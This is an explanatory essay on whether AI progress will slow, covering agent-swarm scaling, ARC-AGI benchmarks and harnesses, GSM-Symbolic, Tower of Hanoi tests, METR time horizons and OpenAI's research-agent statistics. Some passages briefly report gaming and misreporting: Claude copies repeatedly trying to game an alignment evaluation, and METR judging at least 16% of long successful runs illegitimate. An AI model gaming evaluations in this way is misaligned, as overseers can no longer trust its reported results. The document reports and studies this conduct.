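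Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argued in October 2026 that people are too easily impressed by such numbers. He thinks extra agents add little to solving harder problems, though they are plainly useful for finishing many problems sooner. We can't tell from a swarm's size what the last 9,000 agents contributed without further runs on the same problem with fewer agents.

Naam ranks the possible returns from adding agents, from best to worst. If output grows in proportion to the number of agents, doubling output takes twice as many agents. If output grows as the number of agents to the power of 0.5, doubling it takes 4 times as many. At a power of 0.2 it takes 32 times as many, and at 0.1 it takes 1,024 times as many. Logarithmic returns are worse, because each tenfold increase in agents adds only a fixed amount. If each tenfold increase adds five points to a test score, for example, going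 from ten agents to a billion adds 40 points. In the worst case he ranks, each tenfold increase adds less than the one before.

He thinks the clearest experiments with larger teams show logarithmic returns or worse, while forecasts of runaway AI progress assume much better returns. In one model he cites, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of papers, and in another, doubling research labour speeds up software progress about 2.6 times. He concedes that he has less data than he would like and that better ways of dividing up problems could change these results.

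In a test by Anthropic, teams of four AI agents often failed to use what their members knew when making a decision together. The evidence that all four shared pointed to the wrong option, and only one or a few of them held the facts that pointed to the right one. Azhar and Warren (2026), in *Why one AI is better than four*, report that teams from most model families chose correctly in 17% to 36% of runs, while a single agent with all the evidence was right nearly every time. The task is designed to make groups fail, and human groups fail at it too, so it shows a weakness of discussion more than the average value of a second agent.

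Teams of Anthropic's Mythos 5 were the exception in that test, choosing correctly about 85% of the time. Nobody has explained why, but the result matters for judging Naam's case because it makes it risky to extrapolate from earlier models that had little practice in working together. Reinforcement learning on cooperation is new, and OpenAI's Noam Brown told interviewers that it was very difficult to get working. Researchers are also trying other ways to coordinate agents. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) describes a system from Harvard's Kempner Institute in which agents bid for the chance to act, earn or lose virtual money according to their contributions, and gradually specialize.

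Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats the limit on parallel work as one that better technology can raise, so the outcome depends on how fast the limit rises. METR investigated AI research at Anthropic and found no strong diminishing returns so far, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, doubted that its argument mattered much while the underlying models kept improving so steadily. Even if Naam is right about swarms, he has shown only that one candidate for the next S-curve may flatten early.

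### Work that no program can mark

Reinforcement learning on mathematics depends on quick, automatic scoring, as it did in games, but it needs no simulator when a program can check the answer directly. Developers can extend the method by making more work checkable by software. For example, a computer can check a proof written in Lean, whereas most proofs once needed a human reader. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the best-known unsolved problems in mathematics. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* called the claim unverified. Later that month, Mowshowitz's *AI #196* treated the hypothesis as proved and reported that Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the Lean version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Software can check a proof of either length, but people still have to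 confirm that the formal statement matches the hypothesis as mathematicians understand it.

Most training tasks take more effort to prepare than a mathematics problem with a known answer. To practise office work, for example, a model needs an environment with files, realistic programs, an assignment and a way to score the result. Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *Questions about the Future of AI* (2025) that he kept hearing that the number of such environments was the main bottleneck for reinforcement learning. He presumed that good ones had to be complex, realistic and hard to cheat. They also have to reward partial progress, because a model that always scores zero has nothing to learn from. Stronger models worsen the shortage by soon solving the easier tasks every time, but they also ease it because they can make some progress on tasks where a weaker model would always fail. Ngo predicted a similar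 bottleneck in 2020, but nobody has published figures that show how much it slows developers down.

For many kinds of work, more environments won't solve the problem because nobody can write the scoring program. Readers disagree about what makes a good essay. A lawyer's advice may prove wrong only years later, and a manager never finds out what the other decision would have led to. Developers have tried using human judgement instead. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which one they will prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward. This made chatbots much more helpful, but training for too long on these predictions produces answers that score higher than they deserve, much as the boat-racing program collected power-ups instead of finishing the race. Developers also have language models grade answers against written criteria, which carries a similar risk.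 In the same issue that reported the Riemann proof, Mowshowitz judged that AIs "remain remarkably bad" at writing. That is one blogger's opinion, but it is consistent with the difficulty of scoring essays.

Anthropic used parallel agents to work on the problem of unreliable judges. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes an experiment in which a weak model taught a stronger one which of two chat responses was better. A score of 0 meant that the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant that it reached its full ability. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, sharing a forum and an evaluation server, reached 0.97 in another five days at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also scored 0.94 on checking mathematics but only 0.47 on code, and when Anthropic applied it to Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial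 model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The copies also repeatedly tried to game the evaluation. Anthropic acknowledged that the problem was unusually well suited to automation because a program could measure success as a single number.

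## Problems unlike those seen in training

Reinforcement learning improves a model most on the kinds of problem it is trained on. If developers had to prepare training material for every new kind of problem, progress could be no faster than that preparation. Chollet and Marcus raised this worry years before reasoning models existed, when they argued that networks fail on problems very different from their training examples.

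### What the claim predicts

The claim is about a problem's structure, meaning its rules and the combination of steps that solves it. A network that has seen thousands of questions about trains should cope with new speeds and distances because it can fill in between those examples, which the critics call interpolation. It should fail when a question needs a combination of steps that no training example had, even if a person would find the question easy.

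Testing this requires problems that are easy for people, since failure on a hard problem might show only that the problem is hard. The problems also have to be unlike those in the training data, because a model can repeat an answer it has seen or reuse a method from a thousand near-copies. It is hard for outsiders to tell when a model has seen a problem before. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) noted in *The Illusion of Thinking* that models did worse on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition than on the 2024 one, although people did better. One possible reason is that the training data included the 2024 questions.

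Researchers can write new kinds of puzzle and keep them secret, change the details of well-known questions, or make a familiar puzzle larger. Critics have drawn evidence from all three approaches.

### ARC-AGI, versions 1 and 2

In 2019 Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. He designed this toy benchmark so that practice would help as little as possible. A simple puzzle in its style shows three pairs of coloured grids. The first grid in each pair contains blue outlines, and the second is the same except that the cells inside every closed outline are yellow. The solver then gets a fourth grid and has to produce its partner, cell by cell. Each puzzle has its own rule, which uses only basic notions such as objects, symmetry, and inside and outside.

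*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reports that people take about 30 seconds per puzzle. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles by trying out combinations of hand-written operations. Larger language models brought little improvement, and models that answered without reasoning first still did poorly in March 2026. Scores rose in 2024 with test-time training, in which a network trains briefly on a new puzzle's examples before solving it. This method reached 53.5% in that year's competition. OpenAI's o1 and o3 then also made progress by reasoning at length.

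ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with the same kind of grids but rules that take several steps. People need about 300 seconds per task. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24%, using a small network with 4 billion parameters. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the first version and 90.4% on the second in July 2026. The price had also fallen, and Alberto's newsletter essay *OpenAI GPT-5.6* describes GPT-5.6 as scoring over 90% on both versions at a negligible cost per task.

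These scores are weaker evidence of generalization than they seem, because the puzzles turned out to be easy to practise. A program can check the answers, so a developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, and train on the reasoning that led to correct answers. The foundation believes that leading models have had this kind of practice, whether or not their developers intended it. Its evidence includes reasoning by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received a puzzle as a grid of whole numbers and referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. The benchmark assigns those colours to those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark. Gemini had evidently seen ARC puzzles, though nobody can tell from this how much they helped.

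### ARC-AGI-3 and its scoring

The third version, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few keys and sometimes a pointer, but isn't told what the keys do or what counts as winning. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, all of which the player has to figure out by trying things. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private. It made the private games different from the public ones so that practising on the demonstration would help less.

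The score measures how quickly a player learns. For each completed level it is

level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

with a maximum of 115%. The human figure is roughly the median among testers who finished the level. A model that finishes every level with twice as many actions as the human figure therefore scores 25%. The foundation stops a model after five times the human number of actions, at which point a completed level is worth 4%. Later levels carry more weight, and unfinished ones count as zero. A score of 7.8% therefore doesn't mean that a model solved 7.8% of the games.

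The foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and it qualified if at least two of them finished every level, so the 100% figure is a weak measure of how well a typical person plays. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published logs that the average tester scored 48% on the demonstration games. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but the estimate fits the selection rule better than Alberto's statement that people reliably score over 90%.

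At launch, the best score by a leading model was 0.5%, from Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.8 later scored 1.5%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under conditions meant to be the same for every company.

Some of this rise may come from practice on similar games. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3, and it only tied with two other models. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle built from common game mechanics before making a move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks training on games of the same type would produce this pattern, although his test can't show what data Anthropic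 used.

### Astra's two scores

Astra has a second score on the same private games, 99.9%. The difference comes from the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. With the foundation's Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its models. It also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarizes older material when the record gets too long.

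ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results at six settings for how much the model reasons. The table gives four of them, with the cost of each full run.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| high | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

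Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Memory evidently mattered more here than how long the model reasoned about each move.

OpenAI had found the same effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them, the model's score on the demonstration games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

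A harness can also raise scores in a way that reveals little about the model. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% using one that researchers had written with certain games in mind. In another game, it scored 0% with or without that harness. Chollet, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use. By that standard, the adapter is fair. The 99.9% better measures whether Astra can work out unfamiliar games, while the 62.7% is better for comparing it with other companies' models. Many reports compare the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which exaggerates the improvement because the two scores come from different harnesses.

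With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human figure on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that people would still learn from fewer actions than models even after models could finish the games, and it acknowledges that this was wrong. People are still much cheaper. The two headline runs cost about $475 and $342 per game, whereas human testers received about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 if they completed it.

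### GSM-Symbolic

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 arithmetic word problems from GSM8K, a popular test at primary-school level, and turned each into a template with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 5,000 new questions that need the same steps as the originals. They also made versions with extra conditions, and versions with a statement that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. One of these asks how many kiwis Oliver picked over three days and mentions that five of them were a bit smaller than average. Several models subtracted those five from the total.

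The team, mostly from Apple, tested 25 models. Four of them show the range:

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were probably imitating reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. The small models' results fit this conclusion well, but only the irrelevant statements made a large difference for the two strongest models.

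The first objection was statistical. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) argued in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* that the Apple team had treated the score on the original questions as exact. A score of 80% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about eight points either way, larger than most of the drops in the second column. The Apple team accepts in an appendix that its results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but defends its own. Nearly all the models did worse on the new questions, but they all took the same 100 originals, so if those happened to be slightly easier than the variants, every model would show a drop.

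The original questions probably were easier. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) found that the new questions contain larger numbers. They retested 20 of the models with a method that allows for differences in difficulty between questions, and only eight models' scores changed significantly. Allowing for the larger numbers removed the effect in four of those eight. In five of the eight, the effect also disappeared whenever the researchers worded the worked examples differently or asked for a short program.

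Neither objection explains why GPT-4o lost 32 points when irrelevant statements were added to the questions. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 LessWrong post, repeated that test with new questions because Apple never released the original ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 statements to add, and GPT-4o lost about as much accuracy as it had in the original study. GPT-5.5 then filtered out the statements that a sensible reader might take into account, such as a note that three of a player's baskets were later found to be worth two points instead of three. On the remaining 117 questions, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

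GPT-4o, in the same 2024 version that Apple had tested, also did well on the filtered questions, so the new result points to flaws in the test more than to progress since 2024. However, which details count as "irrelevant" is partly a matter of opinion. GPT-5.5 kept 12% of the questions, while a second model used as a judge kept 36%, although the drops in score vanished with either selection. The filter may also have removed the questions most likely to mislead a model. And some of the original errors were clear mistakes. When asked what a customer should pay now, for example, o1-preview reduced every price by 10% because the question mentioned that things had been cheaper last year.

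### The Illusion of Thinking

Shojaee and colleagues, also at Apple, used puzzles that can be enlarged without changing the rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves, 8 need 255 and 10 need 1,023. A model that has understood the method should only need more steps to solve the puzzle with more disks.

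The researchers ran each puzzle 25 times per model and size, and a simulator checked every move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with 5 disks but almost always failed with 8 or more. The accuracy of the other reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also collapsed beyond some size. Near that point, the models began to reason less, although most had plenty of their token allowance left. Including the solution method in the prompt didn't help. In another puzzle, where pairs of people cross a river under certain restrictions, Claude failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. The researchers suspected that the web contains fewer examples of that puzzle.

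*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected that the Tower of Hanoi measured how long a list of moves a model could write out, not whether it could reason. Several models succeeded with 15 disks when asked for a short program that prints the moves. The comment calls these tests preliminary. Programs that solve the Tower of Hanoi are also common in textbooks, so a model may just remember one.

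Small errors adding up over a long list of moves can't fully explain the collapse either. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would complete 31 moves without error 97% of the time and 255 moves 77% of the time. For a model's success rate to fall from nearly perfect to nearly zero, the model must also make more errors per move as the puzzle grows, much as the models did in Sinha and colleagues' running-total task.

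*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, Gemini had to give only a few moves at a time, so the length of the full solution was no longer a problem. It still ran into trouble at around 8 disks. Two copies working together started to struggle at 4 disks and often moved the same disks back and forth endlessly.

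Results on the river puzzle were very different. The original study used a boat for three people and kept adding pairs, but the puzzle has no solution with more than five pairs and a boat that size. When tested only on solvable versions, Gemini reliably moved 100 pairs across in a boat for four. It had most trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. Part of the reported collapse therefore came from a mistake in the test. Claude's failure with three pairs was real, but Gemini had little difficulty with puzzles that small.

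Later models can carry out much longer procedures, as GPT-5 did in the running-total test. That task is simpler than the Tower of Hanoi, but it also requires applying a known method many times without error. As models improve, they can complete more steps before failing, so the 8-disk limit reflected what the models of 2025 could do.

### Learning after deployment

As models solved more of these tests, critics turned to the ability to keep learning from experience, which people have and models mostly lack. A new employee becomes more useful over months by learning from mistakes. A language model's parameters normally stay the same after release, so what it learns on a job lasts only as long as the text that records it.

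Such a record helped Astra on ARC-AGI-3, where most of the gap between its two scores came from preserving what it had already worked out about a game. Astra also took good notes, in a compact shorthand for positions, rules and plans that it invented and carried from level to level. But a game takes a person about 20 minutes at most, and the harness doesn't pass anything on to the next game, so the results don't show whether an agent would be better at a job after ten weeks than after one. As an agent's notes grow, it has to summarize them, and each summary may leave out something it needs later.

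Test-time training comes closer to what the critics have in mind because it changes the network itself. The ARC competitions showed that a network can learn something useful this way from a handful of examples. But they scored each puzzle separately, so a system got no credit for building up skills over many puzzles. Continuing to train a network on new material also tends to damage what it learned before, an old problem known as catastrophic forgetting. A company whose model serves millions of customers would also have to store separate changes for each of them, and its safety tests would have been done on an earlier version of the model.

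If these obstacles remain, models will be poorly suited to jobs that depend on long experience in one place. Developers can partly make up for this by releasing new models often, but each one is trained on data the developer collected, which may not cover how a particular customer's office works.

### Has the line moved too often?

Critics say that each success on ARC-AGI came after heavy training on similar puzzles, or with tools that did part of the work. Gemini's knowledge of the colour code and Opus 5's uneven results on Witness both support the claim about training. *ARC-AGI-3* also argues that reasoning models do well only where the underlying model already knows the field and a program can check the answers, and that people can reason beyond what they know.

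The second part is weaker in Astra's case. Neither of the harnesses behind its two scores contained strategies for the games. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, where it could execute code. There it wrote its own maze solver, with no strategy supplied by a human, and then extended it to deal with guards and patrols. ARC Prize rightly treats that result as the work of a model with tools, which the human testers didn't have.

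The opposing complaint is that critics keep changing what they say networks cannot do. In 2017, Chollet gave turning a product description into code as an example of something networks could not learn. By 2026, the foundation he co-founded was citing the success of AI coding tools as proof of how much reasoning models had improved. The foundation's explanation is that models still depend on training for particular tasks, but now learn chains of reasoning instead of answers. This may be true, but it is hard to test. Developers keep their training data secret, and there is no agreed measure of how similar two problems are, so a critic can always suppose that a problem a model has solved resembled something in its training. Human testers also have relevant experience, since most of them have presumably played video games.

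The solution is to fix the test in advance, as ARC-AGI-3 largely did. Its paper defined beating the benchmark as matching human efficiency on private games the system had never seen. Less than six months later, Astra did so on 55 of them. The other 55 would be a stricter test because the foundation guards them more closely, whereas testing a model on the first set sends those games to the company's own servers. Even so, the strong form of the claim, that networks cannot work out new rules at all, failed on a test designed by its best-known advocate. ARC Prize doesn't consider Astra a general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals, but it had already said at launch that even a perfect score would not prove general intelligence.

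A weaker claim is still plausible, namely that performance falls as problems get further from the training data and that models need far more related practice than people do. Witness supports this claim for Opus 5, and testing Astra on several new private formats would show whether it still holds. If it does, models will gain abilities in new fields about as fast as developers can pay for practice material and ways of checking answers. The foundation expects this, with automation arriving first where data is available and the return on investment is good. Progress would then be uneven, and slow in fields where practice is expensive, but it would not have to stop.

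## From test tasks to real work

Most tests of professional skill are far harder than the games in ARC-AGI-3 but work in much the same way. The model receives a complete description of a problem, such as a programming problem, and all the files it needs, and a program checks the result. In an office, the description may be wrong, the files may belong to another team, and people may disagree about whether the result is good. So the present-day version of the objection to toy benchmarks is that models improve quickly on the parts of a job that someone can turn into a test and more slowly on the rest.

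### How METR builds a time horizon

The numbers forecasters cite most often are METR's time horizons, the measure behind Whitfill and colleagues' estimates of delay. According to a review on the blog emptysqua.re, speeding up a Python program with a graphics processor counts as an eight-hour task on this scale because it takes a human specialist about that long. The model may finish much sooner.

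Human time gives METR a common scale for tests of very different difficulty. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, this makes it possible to follow progress after a single benchmark saturates. METR's first suite combined three sets of tasks. The easiest set had 66 small steps that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds, and the hardest had research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. METR turns the results into a horizon in four steps:

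1. Skilled people do the tasks for pay. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes 1 hour and another takes 4, the length is 2 hours.
2. The model attempts the same tasks, and a program marks each attempt.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that relates the model's success rate to the length of the task.
4. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter reading.

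The curve has the form

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, the model succeeds at two-thirds of the tasks half as long as h and at one-third of those twice as long.

### How much the success rate matters

On METR's first suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. The earlier step-accuracy formula would give an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. The actual drop is much steeper because task length is only a rough guide to difficulty. Some short tasks are hard for the model and some long ones are easy, so it fails one in five even among half-hour tasks.

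The two readings together imply a value for b of about 0.58, from which one can calculate what the same curve would give at stricter levels:

| Success rate | Longest task, in human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 95% | about 2 minutes |
| 99% | about 7 seconds |

The last two rows are extrapolations. METR doesn't publish a horizon at 99%, and measuring one would take many short tasks with nearly flawless marking, because one faulty task in a hundred would account for all the failures allowed.

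When METR's chart reached 16 hours in 2026, Marcus's main objection was that the headline figure didn't measure reliability, which he described as the known weakness of these systems. He wrote in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that "50% is a low bar" and that a model that had outgrown METR's tasks at a 50% success rate still had plenty of room to improve on the same tasks at 80% or 95%.

How much a 50% success rate matters depends on who checks the work. If a program can recognise a correct result, the model needs two attempts on average, which only doubles the price. If a person has to check everything, much of the saving disappears. If nobody can tell good work from bad until later, as with legal advice, a 50% success rate is useless. A reader commenting on *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the trend, makes the same distinction and adds that software failures are usually reversible,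 whereas failures in a military operation are not.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* finds that the stricter 80% horizon is typically four to ten times shorter than the 50% one, but the two could still show similar progress if they rose together. In a risk report published in May 2026, METR put the best public models' horizons at about 12 hours for 50% and 1.5 hours for 80%, and described the two trends as very similar. Earlier in the year, readers of *METR Time Horizons* had suspected that the 80% trend was falling behind. One thought the 80% horizon had stagnated after GPT-4, improved quickly as developers scaled up reinforcement learning, and then returned to its earlier slope. Another suggested that noise had pushed up the latest 50% readings, and some METR staff thought so too.

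### The trend, and the end of the scale

The seven-month doubling time for software tasks comes from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR calculated that if that trend continued, in under five years agents could do a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks.

In January 2026, METR (2026) published a revised suite, Time Horizon 1.1, on which the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days, compared with 109 days on the first suite. Much of the difference came from changes in the tasks. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models had not changed. METR concluded that the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It had timed people on only 5 of the suite's 31 long tasks and estimated how long the others would take.

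METR's horizon estimates become unreliable when its suite has too few tasks that are hard for the model being tested. METR estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, so it needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader. The confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks. An observer could not tell from this result whether progress had sped up or the measurement had become less precise. METR treats estimates above 16 hours on this suite as unreliable.

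Cheating adds to the uncertainty about results on long tasks. According to Metavert, METR reviewed successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. A measured success rate of 50% would then fall to 42% at most if the illegitimate runs were counted as failures.

In November 2026, METR extended the scale with a new suite of tasks that would take people far longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the results for public models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months.

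*METR Time Horizons* attributed the fast pace since 2024 to the scaling up of reinforcement learning, and argued that this scaling would soon have to slow. Its best guess was that progress would slow during 2026 and 2027, with doubling times back at seven months by the end of that period. Ten months later, METR's results showed no slowdown, though the forecast still had a year to run.

### What the tests leave out

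Longer test tasks can still be tidier than real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace office workers. He bases much of his argument on METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. Every task in the original suite had to be automatically scorable, which limited how open-ended it could be. None involved cooperating or competing with others. Few required the model to use a limited resource sparingly, and few carried a severe penalty for a single mistake. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people, so its task lengths may be inaccurate.

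*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that METR's tasks are much "cleaner" than economically valuable work. Nearly all of them come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons to vary greatly between fields. In METR's original study, agents did worse on the messier tasks. In later work, their performance fell substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. Code can pass every test and still be something no project would accept, for instance because it lacks documentation or duplicates an existing function.

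The November update also includes tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The results did not surprise Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tasks. These results are the most direct evidence so far that ability on checkable tasks doesn't fully carry over to other work, but like the first scores on ARC-AGI-3, they can't show that progress has stalled.

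A real project can be harder for agents than a test suite, even when it has a clear score. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 documented steps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's cost comparison of people and agents on this project. METR used interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates of the effort to calculate that people spend about $2,500 on each further 1% gain in speed, mostly on ideas that fail.

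METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record that many volunteers had already tuned. The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 improved the record by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. METR also estimated what it calls the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an agent achieve the same improvement. It was between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model, and above that budget a person achieves more for the same money. The test is severe and METR considers its cost estimates very uncertain, but the differences between generations are large.

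### Research tasks at OpenAI and Google

Developers can avoid the problem of artificial tasks by counting how often agents succeed at the work their own employees give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) did this for January to July. A program based on a language model read the records of agents' sessions, estimated how long each task would have taken a person, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty, but over the last six months of the data, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person an estimated four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

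A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026), gives success rates for work that agents did on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that required code for inference systems, which run trained models for users. An article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives two more figures from the report: 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments in which to train and test models. Agents therefore can't yet reliably relieve the shortage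 of reinforcement learning environments.

How easily a program can check the result doesn't fully explain these differences. Agents did far worse on code for running models than on answering colleagues' questions, even though the code is easier to test. Perhaps this is because such code has to fit into a large existing system, where a change can pass its own tests but slow down everything else. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives figures for broader categories from August to October, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. It also reports that agents need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

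OpenAI's researchers value the agents anyway. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. In October, the median researcher's use of agents was worth $2,400 a day at list prices. Agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, 11 times as much as in May.

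But more activity doesn't necessarily mean more research. In September, OpenAI cautioned that the overall pace of progress probably wouldn't keep up with such figures, because the work that agents can't do becomes the bottleneck. Coming up with ideas is part of that work. Researchers in post-training and safety credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. For the newer model, though, some pre-training researchers had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said their idea started to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

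### Naam's comparison

Ramez Naam, the critic of agent swarms, used these reports to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are wrong about real work. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he estimates that agents at OpenAI reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes. His figure is higher than OpenAI's own because he allowed for ambiguous or unsolvable assignments and for errors in the tools that agents use. Google published a similar chart, covering only one period, when it released Gemini 4 Argon, and Naam reads it as showing 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes.

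He compares these lengths with estimates that extend METR's results to newer models. METR hasn't measured every model, so the estimates use Epoch AI's capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Each five-point rise on the index has gone with a doubling of the 80% horizon. The estimates are almost nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times Naam's figure, and about six hours for Google, 41 times his figure. The original AI 2027 scenario, a widely read forecast from 2025, is too high by a factor of more than 100.

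Part of this gap comes from whom METR timed. Its task lengths are how long a capable programmer who is new to the problem would take, and someone who knows the field well might be up to ten times faster. OpenAI's estimates presumably refer to researchers who know the company's code. If so, the same task could count as five hours at METR and half an hour at OpenAI. Allowing for the full factor of ten would shrink Naam's gaps to about 3 and 4. Naam is right that this difference in timing is too small to explain the whole gap, but it could explain most of it.

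His benchmark figures are also extrapolations. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart he shows is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Using that figure makes the benchmark horizon 15 times his figure for OpenAI, instead of 33 times. This probably understates the gap slightly, because OpenAI's researchers were using newer models by October.

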